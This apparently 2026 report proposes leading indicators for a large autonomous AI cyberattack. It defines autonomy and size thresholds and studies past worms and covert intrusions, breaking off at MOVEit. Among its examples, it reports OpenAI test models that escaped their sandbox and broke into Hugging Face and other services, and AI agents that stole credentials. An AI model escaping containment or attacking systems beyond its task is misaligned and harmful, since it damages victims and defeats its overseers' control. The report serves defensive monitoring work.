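# Leading indicators of a large autonomous AI cyber incident

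## Defining the incident and the warning signs

A cyber incident is an event in which someone gets into computer systems without permission or stops them from working. For most of computing history, people chose the targets and decided what to do once inside, even when their tools ran automatically. AI models now do part of that work, and sometimes all of it. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue of published reports, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which AI involvement was stated or credibly suspected. AI ran 25 of them on its own.

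Large cyberattacks have often followed detectable warning signs, such as a leaked attack tool, a burst of scanning or an unread alert. A leading indicator is a measurement of such a sign, with a data source and a threshold, that changes before the event. Economists, for example, routinely track building permits, which rise before construction does. Choosing leading indicators for a large attack run by AI first requires defining "large" and "run by AI".

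### Basic security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. The exploit often comes later, because a flaw can be in a product for years before anyone works out how to use it to break in.

A patch is a vendor's change to its software that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers learn from its release that there was something to fix, so the period just after a release can be dangerous for anyone slow to update. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix, so called because defenders have had zero days to patch it.

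A worm is hostile software that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone clicking a link or opening a file. Worms can make an incident much larger, because a single release can reach thousands of organisations that the attacker never picked.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to reach a goal. A chatbot that only answers a question about a vulnerability isn't an agent, but the same model becomes one when someone connects it to a computer, tells it to get into a test server, and lets it try something, read the result and try again.

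### How much of the attack the AI runs

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) separates two kinds of risk. "Uplift" means that AI makes human attackers more productive and lets less skilled people join them. "Autonomy" means that the AI is the main operator, from reconnaissance to the final objective. The distinction is useful, but many real cases fall between the two, so it helps to have three grades.

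In an *assisted* attack, a person makes the decisions and AI helps with parts of the work, such as writing a fraudulent email or some code. In a *supervised* attack, the AI carries out most of the steps while a person watches, picks targets or steps in at a few points. In an *unattended* attack, people build and launch the system, but no one makes any decisions once it is running. The catalogue of AI hacking incidents uses much the same three levels, and classes 197 of its 289 cases as assisted, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as carried out by the AI alone.

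One case from the second quarter of 2026 is an example of the middle of the range. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up a group of AI agents there, which compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with their own technical problems. Because a person broke in and gave the agents their instructions, "supervised" seems the fairest grade, though one could argue for "unattended" if the grade covers only what happened after the agents started.

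From here on, an *autonomous attack* is one in which AI chooses and carries out most steps without a person approving each one. This includes supervised and unattended attacks but not assisted ones. The definition depends on approval of each step because that requirement limits an attack to human speed and working hours, whereas a person who checks in twice a day slows it very little.

Officials rarely make these distinctions in public statements. In late November 2026 an attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "AI-enabled". But the journalist Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself.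 On the same day Canada's government described a breach of its own networks in similar terms, and CircleID's *Canada Confirms Government Systems Breached in Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack* adds that the authorities had not identified the AI tools. Because "AI-enabled" fits all three grades, a count of AI-enabled attacks could triple even if none of them were autonomous.

### How large is large

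Three kinds of threshold are in common use: money lost, organisations hit, and the loss of an essential service.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit set up by the insurance industry, combines the first two. As Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* describes, a technical committee rates each event on a five-point scale, based on the number of organisations whose UK operations lost £1,000 or more and their total losses. These include business interruption, data restoration, incident response, extortion payments and knock-on effects. The total leaves out fines, legal liability and harm to individuals, partly because nobody knows those figures soon after an event. Category 1 starts at £100 million in losses, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. Category 5 requires more than £5 billion and, as IT Brew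 (2025) reports, more than 136,000 affected organisations.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) rated the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover a Category 3 event, the grade for losses of £1 billion to £5 billion and more than 2,700 affected organisations. It estimated the UK loss at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted over 5,000 affected organisations, although the attackers had hit only one main victim. Production stopped for about five weeks, at a modelled cost to the company of £108 million a week, or about £540 million in total. Most of the £1.9 billion therefore came from the slow return to full output, the rebuilding of computer systems, and lost business among suppliers and dealers. The cost of an attack depends heavily on the victim's role in the economy and only loosely on how sophisticated the attack was.

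Publicity is an even worse guide. A mass theft of data through the file-transfer product MOVEit attracted wide interest, but the Centre judged that it cost the UK between £100 million and £1 billion and affected less than 0.1% of organisations, as Computer Weekly reported. It was rated Category 2, while the failed CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which faded from the news quickly, was rated Category 3. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, so a high category alone doesn't prove that there was an attack.

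A financial scale can understate harm to people. The Centre gave a middling grade to the attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, but the chair of its own committee said at the launch that the harm to people went well beyond the financial impact. This is the argument for a threshold based on essential services, which governments do use. *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets out six levels, from attacks on individuals up to a national emergency. The second-highest, as DIGIT reproduces it, covers a serious impact on central government, essential services, a large part of the population or the economy.

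Such wording leaves the grader a lot of room. New Zealand's equivalent level covers either disruption of essential services or an impact on key sensitive data, and the three incidents that NCSC New Zealand placed there in the first quarter of 2026 all involved access to people's data. In the British benefits case, it is unclear whether the country lost an essential service. The department took online services down itself as a precaution and kept making payments as normal, according to Martin (2026), *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’*. The online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back six days after the attack, while online pension services were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. People locked out of their accounts would say they had lost an essential service, but those whose pensions arrived on time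 might not have noticed.

For these reasons a *large incident* means, from here on, a cyber incident that passes at least one of two tests:

- it causes losses of £1 billion or more worldwide, counted by the Cyber Monitoring Centre's rules; or
- it stops normal operations for a day or longer at more than 2,700 organisations.

A *large autonomous incident* is a large incident that came about through an autonomous attack.

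Both numbers come from the lower edge of the Centre's Category 3. The Centre counts only UK losses, while the £1 billion here is a worldwide total, so this threshold is somewhat easier to reach. A day's stoppage replaces the Centre's £1,000 test, because under that test an incident that cost 2,700 small firms £1,000 each would count as "large" with total losses of only £2.7 million. The second test is included because worms can stop a great many organisations before anyone has a credible estimate of the cost.

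The threshold gives sensible results for recent cases. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover meets it, but the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op do not. The Centre treated those as one Category 2 event costing £270 million to £440 million, according to Computer Weekly. An attack like the one on Synnovis would also fall short, which is a weakness of the definition, so anyone monitoring for a health service should add their own test for harm to patients.

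A definition also needs a rule for who decides whether an incident qualifies. Published loss figures for past cyber catastrophes are often unsourced, and some come from one newspaper repeating another. The loss estimate should therefore come from a named body that publishes its method, and the central estimate, not just the top of the range, should exceed the threshold. For autonomy, a reasonable starting point is the "confirmed" grade in the AI hacking catalogue, which requires the model's provider, the victim, a government or the lead investigator to say that AI took part and to have evidence such as usage records or recovered instructions. That grade only establishes that AI took part, so the evidence must also show how much of the attack it ran. Twelve months after the event is a fair deadline for both the loss estimate and the evidence of autonomy. The Centre aims to publish within 30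 days, but its statement on Jaguar Land Rover came out about eight weeks after the attack.

### Three routes to a large autonomous incident

Criminals or states can direct agents at targets they have chosen, as in the credential thefts above. This route is the most like ordinary hacking, and the usual sources detect it: security firms called in after a break-in, AI providers who see their models misused, and decoy systems that record their attackers.

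An incident can also occur without anyone intending an attack, when an AI company's own agents act outside the task it gave them. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI described the models' actions as unintended and as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Such an incident can qualify because the definition above doesn't depend on motive. However, its early signs appear mostly in the company's internal logs, which outsiders can't see unless the company shares them.

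The remaining route is software that uses a model to spread by itself. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits and stops where they don't work, while a worm with a model behind it could in principle adapt to each new machine. The closest formally defined concept is self-replication, which Liu and colleagues describe as an AI model deploying a complete working copy of itself onto other machines without human supervision. A worm doesn't have to copy the model, because it could also use one that runs elsewhere. This affects how the worm can be stopped, since a provider can cut off access to a model on its own servers but can't shut down a copy running on the victims' machines.

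One incident can involve more than one route. For example, a criminal might release self-spreading software and then lose control of it. This case belongs under self-spreading software, because the spread would cause most of the damage and is where a defender would have to look.

### What makes a warning sign useful

A warning sign is any observation that might mean a later incident is more likely. Most never become leading indicators, because nobody defines what to measure or what level should raise an alarm. For example, "hackers are talking about AI more" is a warning sign, while a candidate leading indicator would be "the number of working exploits published each week for widely used software, with an alarm above 20", which researchers can check against past data.

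A lagging indicator, such as insurance claims or the Centre's grades, changes after the event. Lagging indicators are often more accurate than leading ones and are essential for tracking what has happened, but they leave no time to act.

*Lead time* is the interval between when a sign could first have been seen and the event. Suppose an exploit appears on 1 March, a defender notices it on 15 March and the attack comes on 22 March. The lead time is three weeks, although the defender had only one week left after noticing the exploit. Measuring from the first possible sighting separates whether there was a warning sign from whether anyone noticed it.

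The *hit rate* is the share of events that the sign preceded. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of event-free periods in which the sign appeared. The invented figures below cover ten years, month by month, for a sign that is supposed to appear a month before an event.

| | Incident in the following month | No incident in the following month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appeared | 4 | 23 | 27 |
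| Sign did not appear | 1 | 92 | 93 |
| Total | 5 | 115 | 120 |

The hit rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 23 out of 115, or 20%. Of the 27 alarms, 23 were false, because incidents are so rare here that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Converting the signs into a probability raises the same problem.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate mean little without each other. A sign that is present every month, for example, has a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. If an event can come up to two years after a sign, instead of one month, nearly any sign will count as a warning of nearly any event. Whoever proposes an indicator should therefore fix the measure, the threshold and the period before looking at the results.

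### Two cases from 2026

The incident must be defined just as carefully. In January 2026, one forecaster might have predicted "a major AI cyberattack this year" and another might have predicted none.

In November, Google's threat analysts reported what they believed to be the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, using a system they named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that the victims appeared to include French websites in media, entertainment and education. Two forecasters who disagreed about whether a major autonomous attack would happen could both claim to be right, one because the attack was fully automated and the other because a set of compromised websites is not a major attack. They could have the same argument about the break-in at Hugging Face. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One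 Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also got into four other services in that incident.

Under the definition adopted here, both cases meet the autonomy requirement, but neither counts as a large autonomous incident. One case involved five outside services, far fewer than 2,700 organisations, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to £1 billion. For exploit_agent, Otto mentions neither a loss nor a number of victims, so that case fails for lack of evidence, and a later investigation could change the result. The first forecaster would need another case to win. The attack on the British benefits system doesn't qualify so far, because it is known to have disrupted only one department and there is no published information on the loss or what the AI did.

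The Hugging Face break-in is still worth recording as a near miss, meaning an event that showed the behaviour or access needed for a large incident but did little harm. On the published evidence, exploit_agent also counts as a near miss.

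## Learning from past attacks that spread fast

No large autonomous AI cyber incident is on record yet, so the closest substitute is older, human-written software that spread across the internet without anyone directing it. Investigators documented four outbreaks in enough detail to reconstruct who could have seen which warning signs beforehand: SQL Slammer in 2003, Mirai in 2016, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. A fifth case, BlueKeep in 2019, had most of the same warning signs but did not lead to a comparable outbreak.

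### SQL Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm attacked SQL Server, a Microsoft database product, and began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. The worm carried no destructive code, but its copies sent out so much traffic that networks failed. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), a statement to the US Congress for its audit office, listed cancelled flights, failed cash machines, an emergency call centre that reportedly shut down, and disruption to two important systems at a nuclear power plant.

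Microsoft released a fix six months before the SQL Slammer outbreak. Ahmad (2002) sent the announcement, *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, to a security mailing list on 24 July 2002. In August, David Litchfield, the researcher who had found the flaws, demonstrated working attack code at the Black Hat security conference, and the worm's author later used that code as a template. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield recalls warning the audience that the next big worm could exploit the flaws if people didn't install the fix. He also guessed, from his firm's security tests, that nine in ten SQL Servers were unpatched before the outbreak.

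By the end of August 2002, anyone who followed the field could have known about the flaw, the exploit and, roughly, the number of exposed servers. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Killing Slammer Is Not Enough* (2003) quotes the security adviser Eugene Schultz complaining that the response team at his own laboratory had rated the flaw below critical. Administrators also had reasons to wait, since a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Berinato's *Patch and Pray* quotes the technology chief of a six-hospital network that Slammer knocked out, who received fixes every day and was "loath to put them in". Berinato adds that the network would have gone down even if its staff had installed every patch they were supposed to.

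After the outbreak, people went back through their logs. Anderson (2003) remembered scans from Italy and Germany in October, and another member of the same mailing list pointed to posts about scans in November and December. A member of a network operators' list reported, in a thread that Ullrich joined, a methodical scan of several networks on 19 January, six days before the worm. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects such reports, noted that a different worm had hit the same product in May 2002. Some of these scans may have been preparation for the attack, but nobody appears to have connected them to a coming worm at the time.

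The security company Symantec went further. Within days of the outbreak, its president said the company had seen signals of the worm in early January, according to OODA Loop's *Better patch management could have slowed Slammer*. By mid-February, a Symantec press release claimed only that the company had detected the worm "hours before it began rapidly propagating". The Register's *Symantec PR bunnies score Slammer own goal* (2003) criticised Symantec for having told only its subscribers. Donelan (2003), in *The minutes seem like hours*, then relayed a report that the alert had gone out about 30 minutes before anyone else detected the worm. In *Symantec detected Slammer worm "hours" before*, claffy (2003) passed on a joke about Symantec's claim of early warning from David Moore, one of the people who had measured the worm. The three accounts of the timing may refer to different observations,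 but a forecaster who believed the first would have concluded that Symantec's sensors gave three weeks' warning.

### Mirai, August to October 2016

Mirai turned home routers, cameras and video recorders into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under central control. It got in by trying 62 factory-set username and password combinations, so there was no conventional software flaw to patch. Its operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working.

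*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) traced the botnet's growth with a network telescope, a system that records traffic sent to a large block of internet addresses. Scanning began from a single address on 1 August 2016, and within 20 hours Mirai had infected 64,500 devices. By September it held 200,000 to 300,000. The attacks that made it famous began on 18 September against the hosting company OVH. On 21 September, Mirai hit the blog Krebs on Security with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. Someone published Mirai's source code on 30 September. On 21 October, attacks on Dyn, a company that directs users to the right servers, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other sites.

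The telescope data show Mirai's scans starting 81 days before the Dyn outage, but an observer in August would have seen only the volume of scanning. The researchers could separate Mirai's scans from the background by a peculiarity that almost no earlier traffic shared, but they relied on the published source code to develop their methods. The volume was still a strong warning sign, since Mirai's login scans soon equaled all other scanning of the same kind.

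Publishing Mirai's source code increased the number of attackers. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of control servers with no shared infrastructure, and the set that attacked Dyn was separate from the original botnet that had hit OVH and Krebs. The Dyn botnet's copies of Mirai showed no sign of further development. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services such as PlayStation that relied on Dyn, so even someone who had correctly guessed the motive would not have predicted most of the victims.

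The same researchers suggest that lookups of the control servers' domain names could be another early sign, because they began weeks before the botnets used the domains. But some early lookups may have been unrelated to the botnets, since one group's first recorded lookup fell on 1 August, the first day of the data, and at least 17% of the domains had expired and been registered by new owners.

### WannaCry, May 2017

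WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware (software that encrypts files and demands payment), broke out on 12 May 2017. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) reports 416,989 connections by 19 May to the "kill switch", a web address that stopped the worm from going further on most of the machines that contacted it.

On 14 April a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that it had reportedly stolen from the Equation Group (Rapid7, 2020). Most observers take that name to mean the US National Security Agency. The tools included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, and DoublePulsar, an implant that lets an attacker run further code on a machine after breaking in. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaws in March. Tutorials circulated on underground forums from the day of the release, according to CyberScoop's *That was fast*.

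Outsiders could detect DoublePulsar by scanning, so they could keep a running count of machines that attackers had already entered, which is rarely possible. SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* reports that on 21 April Below0Day found 56,586 infected machines, while BinaryEdge found 106,410. Microsoft said it doubted the reports. But both firms' counts rose by more than 60% in three days. Below0Day's rose from about 31,000–35,000 on 18 April to 56,586 on 21 April, and BinaryEdge's rose from 106,410 on 21 April to 183,107 on 24 April. A forecaster could have distrusted every total and still concluded that the number was growing fast. Dan Tentler, who ran his own scans, told CyberScoop that anyone could use the implants to load whatever malware they wanted.

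Smaller attacks came before the large WannaCry attack. Kroll's *No Ransom Demand* (2017) describes malware called Adylkuzz that used the same flaws, perhaps starting in late April. Recorded Future's *WannaCry ransomware analysis* cites a bulletin dated 5 May, from a Spanish government-backed response team, that described numerous attacks with WannaCry. If the date is right, the bulletin named WannaCry a week before the large attack.

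Scanning gave no such warning. From 1 to 9 May, Rapid7's honeypots (decoy machines that record attackers) picked up only the usual traffic on the port the worm used, and that traffic jumped only when the outbreak began (Rapid7, 2017).

### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to make recovery close to impossible. It entered through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* reports that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program and that police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. That is not far below the 2,700 organisations in the definition of a large incident. NotPetya reached firms elsewhere through their network links to Ukrainian branches or partners. It infected new organisations for only about three hours and twenty minutes on 27 June.

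The attackers had access to the supplier, M.E.Doc, more than two months before the outbreak. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) identified three M.E.Doc updates that contained a hidden backdoor, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Talos found a remote-control page on the company's server with a timestamp of 31 May, and log entries for 22 June that resembled those from the day of the outbreak. Both were on M.E.Doc's own server, which outside investigators saw only after the outbreak. The tampered updates were also on customers' computers, so a security firm could have found the backdoor by analyzing one, but ESET published its analysis a week after the outbreak.

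The security firm ESET saw one warning sign in time. On 18 May a smaller ransomware attack, XData, struck mostly in Ukraine, and ESET's monitoring showed the malware appearing on machines just after M.E.Doc had run. ESET admits in *TeleBots back supply chain attacks against Ukraine* (2017) that it misread this. Because few machines were affected, it assumed that the attackers had tricked individual users through M.E.Doc's messaging system, and not that they had used the update server. ESET later hypothesized that M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before the attack, which removed the backdoor from most customers' machines, so the attack probably stayed small by accident.

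Patching would have given only partial protection against NotPetya. It used EternalBlue to move within a company's network, but it also used stolen passwords, which work on patched machines too.

### How much warning each sign gave

The table gives the lead time of each sign, as a range where only the month is known.

| Event | Sign | First visible | Who held the information | Lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
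| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | Another worm hits the same product | May 2002 | Network operators | 239–269 |
| | Fix released | 24 July 2002 | Public | 185 |
| | Attack code shown, with a warning of a worm | August 2002 | Conference audience, then public | 147–177 |
| | Scans for the product | October 2002 | Owners of individual sensors | 86–116 |
| | Methodical scan of several networks | 19 January 2003 | A few network operators | 6 |
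| Mirai's attack on Dyn, 21 October 2016 | Surge in scanning | 1 August 2016 | Telescope operator | 81 |
| | First reports of the malware | 31 August 2016 | Public | 51 |
| | Attacks on OVH, then Krebs | 18 September 2016 | Victims, then public | 33 |
| | Source code published | 30 September 2016 | Public | 21 |
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | Fix released | March 2017 | Public | 42–72 |
| | Exploit leaked | 14 April 2017 | Public | 28 |
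| | Implant counts begin | 18 April 2017 | Scanning firms, then public | 24 |
| | Adylkuzz uses the same flaws | Perhaps late April 2017 | Security firms | 12 or more |
| | Bulletin names WannaCry | 5 May 2017 | Public | 7 |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | First tampered update | 14 April 2017 | M.E.Doc and its customers, had they checked | 74 |
| | XData attack | 18 May 2017 | ESET and victims | 40 |
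| | Remote-control page on the server | 31 May 2017 | M.E.Doc, had it checked | 27 |
| | Last tampered update | 22 June 2017 | M.E.Doc and its customers, had they checked | 5 |

For three of the four events, the public had usable information at least three weeks ahead. NotPetya is the exception, because people could learn from the leaked exploit how it would spread inside a network, but only the attackers knew how it would get in.

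The figures are less reliable than they look because each depends on which sign is counted as the start. For the Nimda worm of September 2001, Culp, speaking for Microsoft in *Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, put the gap between fix and worm at hundreds of days, while Dacey told Congress that a patch had come out the previous month. Nimda spread in several ways, so the two may have been counting from different fixes. Culp also gave gaps of 26 days for the Blaster worm of 2003 and 17 for Sasser in 2004, and he already described the gap as shrinking.

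### BlueKeep, the worm that never came

BlueKeep was a flaw in the Windows service for logging in to a machine remotely. An attacker could exploit it without a password, and a worm could have used it to spread. Microsoft released a fix on 14 May 2019. It also patched versions of Windows it no longer supported, which Tenable's *CVE-2019-0708* (2019) attributes to fear of another WannaCry.

The earlier cases would have led anyone to expect an outbreak. On 6 September a working exploit appeared in Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testers. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reports that crashes of the login service then rose from 10 to 100 a day, a sign that people were trying out the exploit. On 2 November the researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that his honeypots were crashing, and Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in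 the wild* (2019) traced the crashes to an attempt at mass exploitation. More than 500,000 systems were still unpatched in November, according to an article on MacSurfer. Microsoft warned that attackers would probably use the exploit for something more damaging.

The attackers had tried to install a coin miner, a program that uses other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency. No worm on the scale of WannaCry followed.

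Researchers offered several reasons why no BlueKeep worm had spread widely. The exploit was unreliable, and Nexus Decode's *BlueKeep attacks are happening, but it's not a worm* (2019) reports that it crashed 10 of Beaumont's 11 honeypots. A machine that crashes doesn't pass on a worm. Jake Williams thought that either this unreliability or the number of patched machines had kept a worm from reaching critical mass. Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Tech Monitor, suggested that attackers had perhaps one chance to use the flaw at scale, faced high risks, and may each have been waiting for someone else to go first. Outsiders can roughly measure patching and exploit reliability, but they can hardly measure attackers' willingness to take the risk.

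### Why the successful attacks mislead

Slammer, Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya were chosen because they happened. We can use them to measure how often a sign came before an attack, but not how often the same sign led to nothing. This selection bias makes any common sign look more predictive than it is.

Dacey's testimony describes two flaws that make a clean comparison. On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced a critical flaw in Windows, and Cisco announced one in the software of its routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Cisco had about 82% of the world router market. Both companies offered fixes, the US government issued warnings about both flaws, and attack code for both was public within ten days. On 11 August the Blaster worm began using the Windows flaw, and it reportedly infected 120,000 computers in 36 hours. By early September, the main American response centre had received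 reports of attempts to exploit the Cisco flaw, but none of an actual incident.

With these two added, the cases look like this:

| Case | Outbreak or major outage | Attack code public first | Many machines exposed | Earlier attack by the same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Mirai and Dyn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WannaCry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NotPetya | Yes | For part of the spread | Yes, through one supplier | Yes |
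| Blaster | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| BlueKeep | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cisco flaw | No | Yes | Unknown | Attempts only |

At least some of the attack code was public before every outbreak, but this was also true of both non-events, so public code doesn't distinguish between them in this group. It is even more common outside the group. Dacey cites a US standards agency's estimate that 30 to 40 new attack tools appeared on the internet every month, which would mean 180 to 240 in the six months between Slammer's fix and its outbreak. An alarm for every new tool would have caught Slammer, but with too many false alarms to be useful.

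The number of exposed machines is not a much better indicator. Having many of them is close to a necessary condition for a fast worm, so a low count is good evidence that one won't come, but BlueKeep had half a million exposed machines and no fast worm followed. Officials issued warnings for BlueKeep, Blaster and the Cisco flaw alike. An earlier attack by the same method is somewhat more informative, though one preceded BlueKeep too.

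WannaCry and BlueKeep differ most clearly in how many machines attackers had entered. For WannaCry, that number passed 30,000 within four days of the leak and kept rising. The most visible sign of BlueKeep attacks was a rise in crashes, which meant that people were trying to break in and often failing. The number of confirmed compromises through one flaw would therefore be a better candidate for a leading indicator than the number of exploits. But this conclusion comes from comparing only two cases whose outcomes were already known, so anyone who adopts the indicator should test it on others.

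Warnings also affect the outcome. US officials made federal agencies report within days on whether they had patched the Cisco flaw, and Williams thought patching might have stopped a BlueKeep worm. If so, a warning that prevented an attack looks like a false alarm in the statistics. A monitoring body should record what defenders did after each warning, or it will discard its most useful indicators.

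Hindsight also distorts the hits. Once people know which port a worm used, they search their logs for that port and find something, as they did after Slammer. They rarely check logs from months when nothing happened. The best protection is to accept a sign only if someone wrote down both the sign and what they thought it meant before the event. Litchfield's published code passes most of this test, although his account of the spoken warning dates from 2010. Symantec's "signals" in early January don't pass it. ESET recorded XData at the time but drew the wrong conclusion, so that sign counts as visible but not understood.

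A fair test would start from flaws rather than attacks. It would take every critical flaw in internet-facing software over several years, record when each sign appeared, and track each flaw for a fixed period, perhaps twelve months, whether or not it led to a fast-spreading attack. Most would not, but those cases are needed to calculate a false-alarm rate.

### Signs that recur, and what changes when AI writes the exploit

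Three signs recur in these cases: a usable exploit becomes public, many machines stay unpatched, and a smaller attack uses the same method first. All three signs come from attacks that happened when writing a reliable exploit required a skilled person.

The publication of exploit code is the warning sign that AI weakens most. Even in 2003, published code made little difference to an expert attacker. Four days after Slammer, Litchfield (2003) judged that his code had saved the worm's author "around 20 or so minutes". It mattered much more for less skilled attackers and for harder flaws. BlueKeep's fix was out for 115 days before the public Metasploit exploit appeared, and attackers then used that exploit, faults included, instead of writing a better one. An AI model that can write working exploits puts unskilled attackers in roughly the position of Slammer's author. Public exploits will still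 appear and add attackers, as Mirai's source code did, but their absence is no longer good evidence that an attack is unlikely. It is safer to assume that attackers can start work when the vendor releases the fix, since they can use the fix to locate the flaw.

The number of exposed machines is still a useful indicator, because a worm needs vulnerable machines to spread, no matter who wrote it. Defenders can also count those machines before any attack. The threshold for concern should be low. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of just 20,000 machines in under an hour, though people had previously thought such small groups fairly safe. If software can switch between several flaws, counting the machines with any single flaw understates the exposure, so the count should cover every machine open to at least one known method of attack. That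 includes machines with default passwords, which Mirai exploited, and machines that install suppliers' updates automatically.

Small attacks are also still worth watching, but they may give less warning. XData came 40 days before NotPetya, and Adylkuzz perhaps two weeks before WannaCry. Part of such a gap can be time people spend working out why something failed and fixing it. The BlueKeep exploit was still crashing its targets eight weeks after publication. The agents that stole cloud credentials in 2026 dealt with their own technical problems during a raid of less than six hours, so a similar fault might now last only hours or days. The hesitation Hutchins described would still restrain a human attacker who has one chance and fears being caught, but it would not restrain an agent that breaks into systems as a side effect of another task. A tenfold rise in crashes, like the one in September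 2019, therefore deserves investigation the day it appears, even if every attack behind it has failed.

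## Learning from past covert intrusions

Slammer, Mirai and WannaCry were obvious once they had started, and much of the warning before them was public. An intruder who wants to read a government's email for months has to avoid detection before and during the attack. Investigators have reconstructed three covert intrusions in detail: the tampering with SolarWinds software discovered in 2020, the MOVEit data theft of 2023, and the XZ Utils backdoor that an engineer found in 2024.

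Lead time is harder to measure for covert attacks, because they can do harm for months before anyone announces them. The SolarWinds attackers started putting their backdoor into the product on 20 February 2020, and the public learned of it on 13 December, so lead time could be measured to either date. A sign between those dates would have come too late to prevent the attack but could still have cut it short.

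### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their internal networks. Intruders hid a backdoor in Orion updates, and the US and UK governments later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The backdoor affected about 18,000 customers, but the intruders later broke into far fewer, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023).

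The SolarWinds attackers rehearsed before the main attack. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that they got into the company's development systems on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could alter Orion without its developers noticing. An update in October carried their test code to customers. The tests ran through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. Nobody seems to have noticed at the time, but researchers at Palo Alto Networks later found altered copies of Orion from October 2019.

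In late May 2020 the US Justice Department saw unusual traffic between an unfamiliar outside system and a server running a trial version of Orion, according to the Wired reporting in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant also came across the breach then. Investigators asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers found no vulnerability in their code. In August the department bought Orion, presumably because it no longer saw a threat. ReversingLabs, summarising press reports, adds that the finding did not reach the FBI or the National Security Agency (NSA) for half a year. Mandiant's parent company, FireEye (2020), announced the campaign on 13 December, months after Mandiant had handled a trace of it without recognising it.

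The security firm Volexity (2020) saw another part when it dealt with three break-ins at one think tank by an intruder it called Dark Halo, who was after the email of particular people. The third break-in, in June and July 2020, came through the think tank's Orion software. Because the intruder had already come back once, another return gave little reason to look for a wider explanation. Volexity published its account the day after FireEye's announcement.

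Only SolarWinds was in a position to compare reports from different customers. Its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two customer reports that the company connected with the backdoor only in hindsight. SolarWinds investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, and found no cause. The first report fits the Justice Department's case, though SolarWinds doesn't name the customer. The second report came in November 2020, and again the company didn't find the backdoor. The attackers had tampered with the process that turns source code into a finished product, so engineers who checked the source code for mistakes could easily have found nothing wrong.

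The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023. It later dropped the case permanently (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025), so the case will never lead to a trial about what the company knew.

According to Schneier on Security's *Latest on the SVR’s SolarWinds Hack* (2021), the attackers worked from servers inside the United States, where legal limits on NSA surveillance left a gap in government monitoring. They also made their traffic look legitimate.

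### MOVEit, 2021 to 2023

A criminal group called Clop used a zero-day in the file-transfer product MOVEit to steal data over a US holiday weekend, on 27 and 28 May 2023. SC Magazine reports that the victims included the BBC and British Airways. The vendor announced the flaw on 31 May.

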